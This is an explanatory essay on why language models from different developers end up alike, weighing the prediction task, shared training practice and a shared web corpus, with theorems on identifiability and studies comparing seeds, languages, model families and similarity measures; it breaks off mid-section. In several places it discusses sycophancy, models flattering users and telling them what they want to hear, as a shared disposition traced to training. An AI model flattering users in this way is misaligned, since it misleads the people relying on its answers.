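# Why different language models end up alike: the prediction task or shared training practice

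## The two explanations and what each predicts

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many companies and research institutes build them, often in competition, yet the models resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the dominant answer was that time is a river. Models from rival developers also make some of the same mistakes, and they organize information internally and flatter users in similar ways.

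There are two main explanations for why language models end up alike. The task explanation is that predicting human text well forces the same internal structure and habits on any model, whoever builds it. The practice explanation is that developers use the same training methods, fine-tuning data and teacher models, all of which could have been different. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment training, memorization, contamination and generalization as possible causes and leave the question to later work.

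### How developers make a language model

The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimizing the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Olmo 3 models, for which the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code of every stage, went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way.

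Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, includes an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, a list of dated events and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, also names Bush, but it responds as an assistant would, giving his dates in office and then stopping.

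Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and it usually has three parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts, with the same prediction objective used to train the base model. Tülu 3, an open recipe that several developers have adopted, uses about a million examples, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o.

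Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons in which a person, or another model acting as judge, picks the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model on these choices. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The language model is then trained to maximize the expected score minus β times a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from where they started, so a larger β keeps it closer to its starting point. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Because the penalty in RLHF limits how far each model moves, similarities among models that existed before this stage can survive it.

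*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's output, for instance by comparing a math answer with the known solution. Tülu 3 used RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts, but developers of later reasoning models have made it a much larger part of training.

At each layer, a model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called the layer's representation of the input. Researchers cannot match these numbers one for one across models, and the lists may differ in length, so they instead compare the patterns of similarity among inputs within each model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function f from inputs to vectors and measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩. Two models have similar representations if inputs that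 lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.

### The task explanation

Huh and colleagues supply the fullest argument for the task explanation, at least where representations are concerned. They describe three pressures toward likeness:

- Many tasks. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Next-token prediction is in effect a huge number of tasks, because continuing a recipe, a proof and a quarrel all require different knowledge, so little room remains for models to differ.
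- Capacity. If some best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, and two large models are therefore more likely to meet there.
- Simplicity. Deep networks lean toward simple fits to their data, and on this hypothesis larger ones lean harder. That would keep a model with billions of spare parameters from settling on some needlessly complicated scheme of its own.

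They also prove a result about an idealized world made up of discrete events, which images and sentences both record without losing information. In this world, a learner is trained to distinguish observations that occurred close together from observations drawn at random. Given enough data, it can arrive at a representation in which the similarity of two observations a and b equals log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], up to a constant. This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Lossless recording leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a learner that sees only images and a learner that sees only text end up with the same similarities.

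The proof doesn't directly apply to chatbots, because it covers learners that contrast pairs of observations, and language models don't train that way. Text also leaves out much of the world it describes, as Huh and colleagues concede. They suggest that models can agree only up to the information their sources share.

Their argument also covers only representations, while the strongest form of the task explanation covers behavior too. People flatter, hedge, repeat old sayings and make predictable reasoning errors in writing, so a model that predicts their writing well must be able to do the same. The explanation is weaker on why a model that can produce these habits would do so by default. A base model can continue a sycophant's letter or a blunt reviewer's report, depending on the preceding text, and something still has to determine which one the finished assistant sounds like.

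### The practice explanation

Post-training is an obvious candidate for explaining why models end up alike, because developers have made many of the same choices there. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) says that training pipelines have "converged on a quasi-standard". Developers often use the same datasets, too. The Moxin developers pretrained their own base model, then applied SFT and DPO using Tülu 3's data (*7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM*, 2024). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that every stage of the Tülu 3 recipe carried over easily to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Tülu 3, Moxin and OLMo 2 therefore have different base models but learned how to behave as assistants from largely the same material.

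Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, a practice called distillation. Lambert says makers of open models commonly distill from closed commercial ones. He writes that for most supervised fine-tuning data, output from stronger models is now better than what human writers can provide at scale. If many developers use the same few teacher models, their own models can end up alike even if none of them has learned anything about the world.

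Human raters may also make models alike. Developers buy preference judgments from specialized vendors such as Scale AI, and Lambert describes these vendors as being in short supply. Rival developers therefore plausibly train on the opinions of some of the same people, though this is an inference from how the market works. Even different raters could push models the same way, because many people like long, agreeable answers.

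A shared architecture can also make networks look alike, even before they have learned anything, and nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared models using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. Networks with random, untrained parameters scored 0.864 against one another, while trained models scored 0.612. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training on human text brought two models together. But architecture cannot explain all of the similarity. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) included a model that is not a transformer and found common structure across all five models at the final layer, although not in the middle layers.

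Even Huh and colleagues accept that the field may be converging partly because of its own habits. They note that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that ideas tend to succeed when they suit the available hardware. But Lambert finds that post-training recipes still vary widely despite the "quasi-standard", and that the variety has grown as developers acquire more tools. If models remain similar as their recipes become more varied, the practice explanation gets harder to defend.

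### The shared corpus

Models may also be alike because they were all trained on the same web text. This third explanation is easy to mistake for either of the other two.

The claim that all good predictors of human text end up alike is stronger than the claim that all good predictors of a particular web crawl do. The stronger claim includes models trained on private letters, medieval chronicles or transcripts of village meetings, while the weaker one is limited to models trained on the text that developers actually use. Nearly every comparison of existing models tests only the weaker claim.

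A good part of that text comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has published free archives of web pages since 2008. Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of the archive. The true number may be higher, because the developers of some prominent models, including GPT-4, disclosed nothing about their data. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. Common Crawl also lists models from Google, Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute as built on its data.

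The archive is an unrepresentative sample of human writing. The crawler favors sites that many other sites link to, English dominates, and as of Baack's study, Facebook and the *New York Times* blocked the crawler from most or all of their pages. Most developers use a version of the archive that someone else has filtered. Teams that filter it independently can still keep a lot of the same text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish text that two separate teams had both kept.

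Training practice also shapes the corpus. To pick good web pages for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of desirable text, including WildChat and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. They used the classifier's scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. Older chatbots' writing therefore influenced which human writing the new model saw most often.

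*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) says that completely independent training data is unattainable at the scale of today's large models, so researchers can't compare truly independent models. It treats how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world as an open question.

### Where the predictions differ

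All three possibilities can explain the river metaphor, but they predict different results when researchers vary one part of training and hold the others fixed.

| What to compare | Task explanation | Shared corpus | Practice explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models from different developers | Already alike | Already alike, to the extent that their text overlaps | Much less alike than the finished assistants |
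| Models pretrained on unlike text | Still alike, at least on matters that both bodies of text cover | Less alike as the overlap shrinks | Alike again once they go through the same post-training |
| One base model, unlike post-training | Likeness survives | Likeness survives | The models diverge along with their recipes |
| Larger models | More alike as prediction improves | More alike, with the quirks of the crawl in common | No more alike from size alone |

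The distinctions in every row of this table are less clear in real models. Even base models, which should be the cleanest test because nobody has yet trained them to be assistants, can be affected by shared training practice. After the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, a step that developers call midtraining. About 8% of it was synthetic reasoning text, including traces from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, and another 6% was instruction data. The developers included this data to prepare the model for post-training. When two recent base models behave alike, they may already have been trained on text from some of the same models, so older base models are better evidence.

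The growth of similarity with scale is ambiguous evidence too. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites findings that, inside a multilingual model, the representations of a sentence and its translation grow more alike with training and capacity. The task explanation predicts this trend, but the similarity is weaker for languages with little training text, so the amount of data matters as well as the size of the model. Comparisons between developers are also hard to interpret because larger models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually been trained on more synthetic data.

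Both explanations could be partly right. Pretraining could make a habit likely, and shared training practices could make it nearly universal. In that case, the useful question is how much each contributes.

### Representations, answers and dispositions

Language models can be alike in at least three ways. They can have similar representations. They can give similar answers to the same prompt, which is called output homogeneity (the term also covers one model giving similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly). They can also have similar dispositions, which are tendencies that show up across many prompts, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

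Models can represent a problem similarly and still answer it differently. Usama and Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families and found that representations were more similar between models that gave different answers (0.951) than between models that gave the same answer (0.906). They also split each network at the first layer where they could detect whether the model would get the problem right. Similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Untrained networks score close to 0.875, so the early similarity may come more from architecture than from learning. The drop still shows that models can take in a problem similarly and then process it differently. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models from four developers with their post-trained versions, argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.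 If so, the prediction task could determine much of what a model represents, while shared training practice shapes how the model uses it.

The task explanation fits similar representations more naturally than similar answers, because its main argument is about representations. A perfect predictor of human text would reproduce the whole distribution of human answers, with common metaphors appearing often and unusual ones occasionally. Two perfect predictors would have the same distribution, but neither would give the same reply nearly every time. The task explanation can therefore account for models saying "time is a river" as often as people do, but if they say it far more often, something has narrowed the distribution, and good prediction is an unlikely cause.

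The cause of a disposition matters a great deal because developers want to remove the bad ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that models invented cutoff dates for their knowledge and opened replies with "As an AI language model". These habits were associated with synthetic instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, so the developers filtered those instructions out for some of the models. Developers can fix other faults that come from training practice in the same way, by replacing the data or method responsible. A fault that comes from predicting human text would be harder to remove. It might persist after a change of preference dataset, and developers would have to train against it deliberately. If the fault comes from the shared corpus, they would need different pretraining text, which is expensive and hard to find at the scale that large models require. Yang and colleagues trace most sycophancy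 to stages before preference optimization, which many researchers have blamed, and so recommend that developers start with the data for pretraining and SFT.

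## Language models trained from different random seeds and in different languages

Part of the case for the task explanation doesn't need an experiment. It follows from the loss that developers minimize in pretraining.

### What perfect prediction settles

Write x for the preceding text, y for the next token, p(y | x) for the token's true probability in the training text and q(y | x) for the model's estimate. Pretraining lowers the average of −log q(y | x). Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), the average splits in two:

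average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain for someone who knew every true probability. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Training can't change the entropy, so it can only reduce the divergence. Two models with zero divergence on the same text would make identical predictions, regardless of who built them.

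This is the purest form of the task explanation, with two limits. The distribution p depends on the training text, so models trained on different text have different targets. The result also applies only to contexts that occur in that text, and much of what people type to a chatbot doesn't occur there.

Models that make identical predictions can still have different representations. The last layer of a language model turns the context into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row per token. The product Wh gives every token a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ leaves the scores unchanged, because (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh, so every prediction stays the same.

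If A is a rotation, this hardly matters, because rotations preserve the distances and angles between inputs. But A can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which may move two inputs that were close together far apart. Two perfect predictors could therefore look quite different under the measure of Huh and colleagues, which relies on inner products.

Under a mild condition, though, A is the only freedom left. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a large family of models. The argument is short. Pick a reference token 0, and write w_y for the row of W that belongs to token y. The normalizing constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, which leaves

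log p(y | x) − log p(0 | x) = h(x) · (w_y − w_0)

A second model with the same probabilities has the same left-hand side, so its h′ and w′ must give the same products. Let L be a matrix whose columns are the differences w_y − w_0 for M tokens, where M is the number of entries in h and the tokens are chosen so that the columns are linearly independent. Let L′ be the second model's matrix for the same tokens. Then Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′, so h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′. The fixed matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ therefore converts the second model's representation of any input into the first's.

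The condition, called diversity, requires the representations and the token vectors to span the whole space rather than lie in a flat slice of it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider it easy to satisfy for a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The networks that produce h can have any architecture.

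The theorem requires both models to use lists of the same length, but models from different developers often don't. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement. When two models with lists of different lengths make identical predictions, a linear map still connects the parts of their representations that affect the output. Certain properties then hold in all such models or in none. One example is that a flat boundary separates the texts for which the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those for which it would answer "no".

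Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extended this idea from the last layer to earlier ones in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They proved that independently trained copies of the same model agree at an intermediate layer up to a rotation and an error that grows with how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. They note that this effect is difficult to measure in practice.

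### Why nearly perfect prediction settles less

No real model gets the divergence to zero, and the theorem's conclusion need not hold even approximately when the divergence is small. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can have predictions that are arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map brings their representations close together.

Their construction starts with a model in which each token has its own direction and the representation of each context points toward the most likely next token. The second model is a copy with the directions reshuffled among the tokens and the context representations moved to match, so both models still rank the same token first. Lengthening all the token vectors pushes the probability that both assign to that token toward 1, and they then disagree only about tokens that neither would ever produce. In a simulated pair, Nielsen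 and colleagues raised the length from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. After the best linear matching, the correlation between the two sets of representations never rose above 0.001.

Once a language model is nearly certain that "Paris" comes next, the loss barely depends on whether "Lyon" or "banana" is the second most likely word, although the layout of the representation does depend on it.

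Something similar can happen in ordinary training. The same researchers trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One run placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the representations correlated at only 0.55. Those representations had only two dimensions, which is very few. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, as the capacity argument for the task explanation predicts.

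If no token's probability ever falls below some floor τ, two models whose predictions are close enough must have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) showed in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that the squared distance between the models' scores is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, and that close scores imply similar representations. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for real language models.

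Developers often distill a model by training a student to match its teacher's probabilities, usually measuring the match with KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues found that image classifiers distilled this way could lose attributes that a simple linear test could detect in the teacher. As a form of shared training practice, a shared teacher therefore explains why models give the same answers better than it explains why they have the same representations.

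### Models that differ only in their random seed

In theory, near-perfect predictors can differ, but training might still make them alike. The simplest way to check is to train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and other chance choices. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, by computing the KL divergence between the seeds' next-token predictions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

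Until about step 16 of training, every model gives all tokens roughly equal probability. Between steps 16 and 256, models trained from different seeds converge sharply because they are all learning how common each word is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they move apart as they start to use context, which each model initially uses differently. They then slowly converge again. This second convergence begins around the time induction heads form, which are parts of the network that help it pick up patterns from earlier in the same text.

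The loss keeps falling while the models diverge. It measures how far each model's predictions are from the text, and two models can both get closer to the text while making different errors. They only have to become similar once both are very close to it.

The larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones never really reconverged, and finished training about as far apart as they began. Untrained models resemble each other simply because they have learned nothing yet, so this result is weaker evidence against convergence than it may seem. Smith, Reddy and Schwab, in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, found a compatible pattern in a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their variants differed in seed, data order or data subset, and the variants' output distributions became more similar during training.

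The Pythia models trained from different seeds also converged much more on function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, and on frequent tokens generally, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the finished models were less alike than the untrained ones. This makes it harder to explain the shared answers of chatbots by prediction alone. The "river" in "time is a river" is a noun, and predictions of nouns tend to differ even between models trained with an identical recipe. However, Fehlauer and colleagues tested only small models, and the trend with size suggests that large ones would be more alike.

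The models were all trained on the same corpus, the Pile, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the prediction task from the effect of the shared corpus. It is mainly useful as a baseline for how much models differ by chance when their architecture, data and training method are identical.

### Different architectures and different English corpora

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, varied the models' design, training data and size as well as the seed. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, or saved copies, of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus. Some were transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, two designs that carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

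For each checkpoint, they recorded the probability the model gave to tens of thousands of English words in context. Then they tried to predict those probabilities with a linear regression on three simple quantities:

- how common the word is
- how often it follows the preceding four words
- how close its meaning is to the words around it

At best, these three explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. Every model also went through the same phases, with word frequency dominating first and longer word sequences dominating later.

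The 98% figure comes from early in training, when the models performed worst and were doing little more than counting words. The regression's fit then dropped sharply, and it dropped most for the largest Pythia models, though it stayed above half. The regression leaves out much of what makes a large model useful, and perhaps much of what makes it resemble other models in interesting ways.

Michaelov and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training 18 models, six seeds for each of the three architectures, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of any two models correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are alike because they are all transformers. But two models can correlate highly and still make different predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that predict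 only from word frequencies would correlate almost perfectly even if one were far more confident than the other, which is why they used KL divergence.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the prediction task may be the largest factor behind these phases, and perhaps the decisive one. Their evidence supports this conclusion about the phases but is weaker on whether the corpus matters, since both corpora are largely English text from the web. Word-sequence counts from one corpus predicted the models trained on the other about as well as counts from the models' own training corpus, so the two corpora must be statistically quite similar.

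### One model per language

Models trained in different languages come much closer to having separate training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) used Goldfish, a family of small transformers each trained on a single language, with its own corpus and vocabulary. The paper compared nine languages, including English, German, Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, which makes 36 pairs.

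The first experiment gave each model the same sentences in its own language and measured the similarity of the models' representations by centered kernel alignment. At the last layer, the average score was 0.78 for sentences paired with their translations and 0.17 when the pairs were shuffled so that sentences no longer matched. The English and German models scored 0.82 with each other, while the Chinese and Arabic models scored 0.64. The score generally fell as the grammars became less alike, and it rose with the amount of training text.

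Next, they looked for a map from one model's representations to another's. The most restrictive map they tried was a single rotation (reflections allowed), chosen to bring one model's representations of about 4,000 sentences as close as possible to the other model's representations of the translations. For sentences not used in the fitting, the rotated representation was closest to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible maps brought the representations closer to their targets on average but matched the correct translation less often, about 81% of the time.

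None of the theorems about perfect prediction gives a reason to expect this. They require models to have equal predictions, which an English model and a German model never have because they assign probabilities to different tokens. Even where the theorems apply, they allow stretching and shearing, whereas here a rotation was nearly enough to match the two models.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the German model could actually use what came out of the English one. The test, called activation patching, goes like this:

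1. The English model processes a prompt such as "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its internal state at the word "France".
2. The German model processes a German prompt about a different country.
3. At that country's name, the researchers overwrite the German model's state with the rotated English one, from a chosen layer up to the last.
4. They check whether the German model now gives a higher probability to Paris.

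In German, the rotated English state succeeded for 85% of the pairs of countries. Patching in the German model's own state for France, which sets the ceiling for any map, worked 98% of the time. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated English state succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with ceilings of 76% to 98%. Random states with the same overall statistics succeeded in about 50% of cases, and English states without the rotation did worse.

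I would not read too much into the word "flips", which Zhou and colleagues use for these results.

Their measure counts any rise in the probability of the donor's capital as a success, even if the German model would still name another city. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to suit the test. Even so, the rotation transferred a specific fact from one model to another, although it was fitted on whole sentences unrelated to this task. It also did better than the random states on six other kinds of fact between English and German, though three of those tests were too small to be conclusive.

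*A theory of platonic representations in language models* offers a reason why this could happen. It uses pairs of artificial languages in which every sentence is generated from a hidden tree. The two languages share rules for the upper, more abstract levels of the tree but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model has to infer the hidden upper levels, whichever language it is learning. Separately trained transformers became similar in their middle layers when they processed translated sentences, and more so when the languages shared more levels.

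These models had no text in common, so models can end up alike without a shared corpus. The experiment can't establish how much abstract structure natural languages share, because the researchers put the shared structure there themselves. The experiment also helps explain why the monolingual models needed a rotation, since two models can have the same pattern of neighbors but store it along different directions. In the artificial setting, a single model learned to use the same directions for both languages only when its training data contained enough sentences that mixed them.

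### What the monolingual models still have in common

The Goldfish models share an architecture and a training recipe, which could explain their similarity. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on five models of roughly a billion parameters from different research groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Translated sentences averaged 0.71 and shuffled ones 0.18. All five models are transformers, and the Chinese one is a version of the English one, Pythia, so they share more than the objective of modeling text, which the researchers describe as the only thing they have in common.

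The shuffled comparison rules out some effects of architecture, since the same networks produce both scores. But shuffling removes matches in surface features as well as in meaning. Long sentences usually have long translations, and numbers and many names carry over between languages, so some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.17 could come from these features. The patching test is stronger on this point, because a German model couldn't identify the capital of France from the length of a sentence.

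The training text could also make the models similar. An audit of the nine main corpora found at most 0.1% English in the non-English ones, so stray English is unlikely to explain the results. However, a language detector would count a German translation of an English article as German. Web text in many languages includes translated news, product pages and encyclopedia entries, and original writing online tends to follow the same genres and cover the same events. A Polish model and a Portuguese model have therefore both learned from the modern web, even if no sentence appears in both corpora. Separating the effect of the prediction task from that of the modern web would also require text from another era, such as the historical corpora on which a few researchers have trained models.

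With those reservations, the monolingual results are the best evidence so far that the prediction task makes models' representations alike. These are base models trained on different languages, so neither shared post-training nor a common English crawl can explain the similarity. The results are much weaker evidence about behavior, because models can agree on a country's capital, which has one right answer, and still differ in the metaphors they use.

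### Base models from several families

Comparisons among well-known model families cover larger systems but control for fewer variables. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), for example, found that five small models arrange emotions in nearly the same way, but it leaves open whether the cause is the training objective, the architecture or the way human language expresses emotion.

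Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 base models from six families. At matching relative depths, the representations of most pairs of models scored above 0.7 on centered kernel alignment, with a modest drop near the last layers. Scrambling the context lowered the agreement. When a prompt shifts the focus from a word in general to the feelings it evokes, for example, the word's representation moves, and the pattern of these movements in one model helped predict the pattern in another. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test resembled the strongest model more closely, and this resemblance correlated more strongly with test scores than with model size.

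However, some of these models are related. The three Ministral 3 models are pruned and distilled versions of a larger Mistral model, and Google trained the two Gemma 2 models by distillation from a larger teacher model.

Agreement between models also depends heavily on whether one compares all sentences or only similar ones. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the distances between sentences in 16 models. The models' distances correlated at about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only at about 0.10 among each sentence's nearest neighbors. In other words, models agree that a recipe is far from a court ruling, but agree much less about which of two recipes is closer to a third. Perhaps prediction rarely depends on such fine distinctions, so the loss does little to enforce them.

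Agreement was also weaker, at 0.33, among sentences that share a grammatical form but differ in meaning. It fell when Wu and Khosla replaced sentences with lists of words, or with "jabberwocky", which keeps the grammar but uses invented words. In another test, they edited the sentences given to one model but not the other. Changing logical scope, meaning which part of a sentence a word like "not" or "every" applies to, reduced agreement much more than changing who did what to whom. The broad geometry that models share is therefore much more sensitive to some aspects of meaning than to others.

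In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found other limits in four small transformers and a Mamba model. They rotated all five into a common space and checked whether an input's representation in one model could pick out the same input in another. At the last layer, this worked 91% to 93% of the time, against 3% by chance. In the middle layers, rotation worked only 26% to 40% of the time, while unrestricted linear maps worked 56% to 67% of the time. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern across layers. Part of the conflict probably comes from the measures, which researchers dispute.

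The common space also failed on mathematical expressions, with 30% accuracy where chance was 10%. But Gabriel and colleagues had fitted it on ordinary prose. When they added computer code and other languages to the fitting data, accuracy on code and those languages rose from 45% to 84%, so the models may represent mathematics more similarly than the first test suggests. Mamba's nearest neighbors matched the transformers' less often than the transformers' matched one another's, so shared architecture seems to account for some of the likeness.

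*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a 2026 study of small models, compared how they arrange directions for different categories of statement. The arrangement was absent in the input layer, before the networks had computed anything. Agreement averaged 0.861 within families and 0.786 between them. The difference of less than 0.08 is a rough estimate of how much belonging to one family adds, even though models from one family usually share a developer, a design and much of their data. Practices common to all developers would raise both averages equally, so this comparison can't detect their effect.

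## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the dispute over its measurements

Language models all learn from text, so even a careful comparison among them can't rule out every shared cause of their similarity. Comparing them with vision models rules out several. If a network trained only on images and one trained only on text represent the world in similar ways, the reason can't be a shared text corpus or a shared way of training assistants.

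### Comparing captions with pictures

Early research on whether neural networks end up alike mostly compared image classifiers. Huh and colleagues recount that in 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one classifier to the last layers of another through a simple learned connection. The hybrid still performed well, although one network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the project that extended this work to language began in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when Minyoung Huh was a graduate student in Phillip Isola's laboratory.

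"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In the paper's analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the world that produces them is the object. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on one statistical model of that world. The proposed causes are training on many tasks, large capacity and a bias toward simple solutions. All three should grow stronger as models scale up, so the hypothesis predicts that better models will be more alike than worse ones. Much of the later dispute is about whether that trend is real.

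Huh and colleagues first looked for convergence among models in a set of 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 standard tasks each model performed at 80% or more of the best model's score, then compared models with similar counts. Strong models resembled one another more than weak ones did. But 61 of the 78 were ResNets, an older network design, and most of those were each trained on a different image collection, many of them synthetic. The strong models may therefore look alike partly because they were trained on similar photographs.

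The similarity between vision models and language models is harder to explain away. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Language models more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Longer captions raised the similarity too, as expected if it can come only from information that both the picture and the text contain.

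The highest score was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Whether 0.16 is large depends on how the measure works.

### Neighbor overlap and CKA

The score of 0.16 comes from mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. For each input, one lists the k inputs that lie closest to it in model A and the k that lie closest in model B, and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is the average of that count divided by k. Here is an invented example with six pictures and k = 2:

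| Picture | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | wolf, sled | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | wolf, dog | 2 |
| Sled | car, bus | dog, wolf | 0 |
| Car | bus, sled | bus, sled | 2 |
| Bus | car, sled | car, sled | 2 |

The models share 9 of 12 neighbors, which gives a score of 0.75. The mismatches mainly involve the sled, which looks like a vehicle but appears in text alongside dogs.

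Some overlap would occur by luck. If the language model's two neighbors were a random choice from the five other pictures, each of the vision model's neighbors would have a 2/5 chance of being among them, so the expected score would be 0.4. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors and n inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and n = 1,024, which puts chance at about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is roughly 16 times that, but the two models still share, on average, fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbors.

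Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of inputs into account. One writes down the inner product of each pair in a table K for the first model and a table L for the second, then subtracts row and column averages to get K̄ and L̄. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change its CKA score, but stretching it in one direction does. Changing the distances between items doesn't affect neighbor overlap as long as the lists of neighbors stay the same. In the example, the language model could place the car and the bus much farther from everything else and still score 0.75 on neighbor overlap, but its CKA would change.

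Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred neighbor overlap because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That reason is sensible, but they chose the measure after CKA had given a weak result, so it was worth checking how much their findings depended on the choice.

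### How large networks score high by chance

Both measures can give large networks higher similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes.

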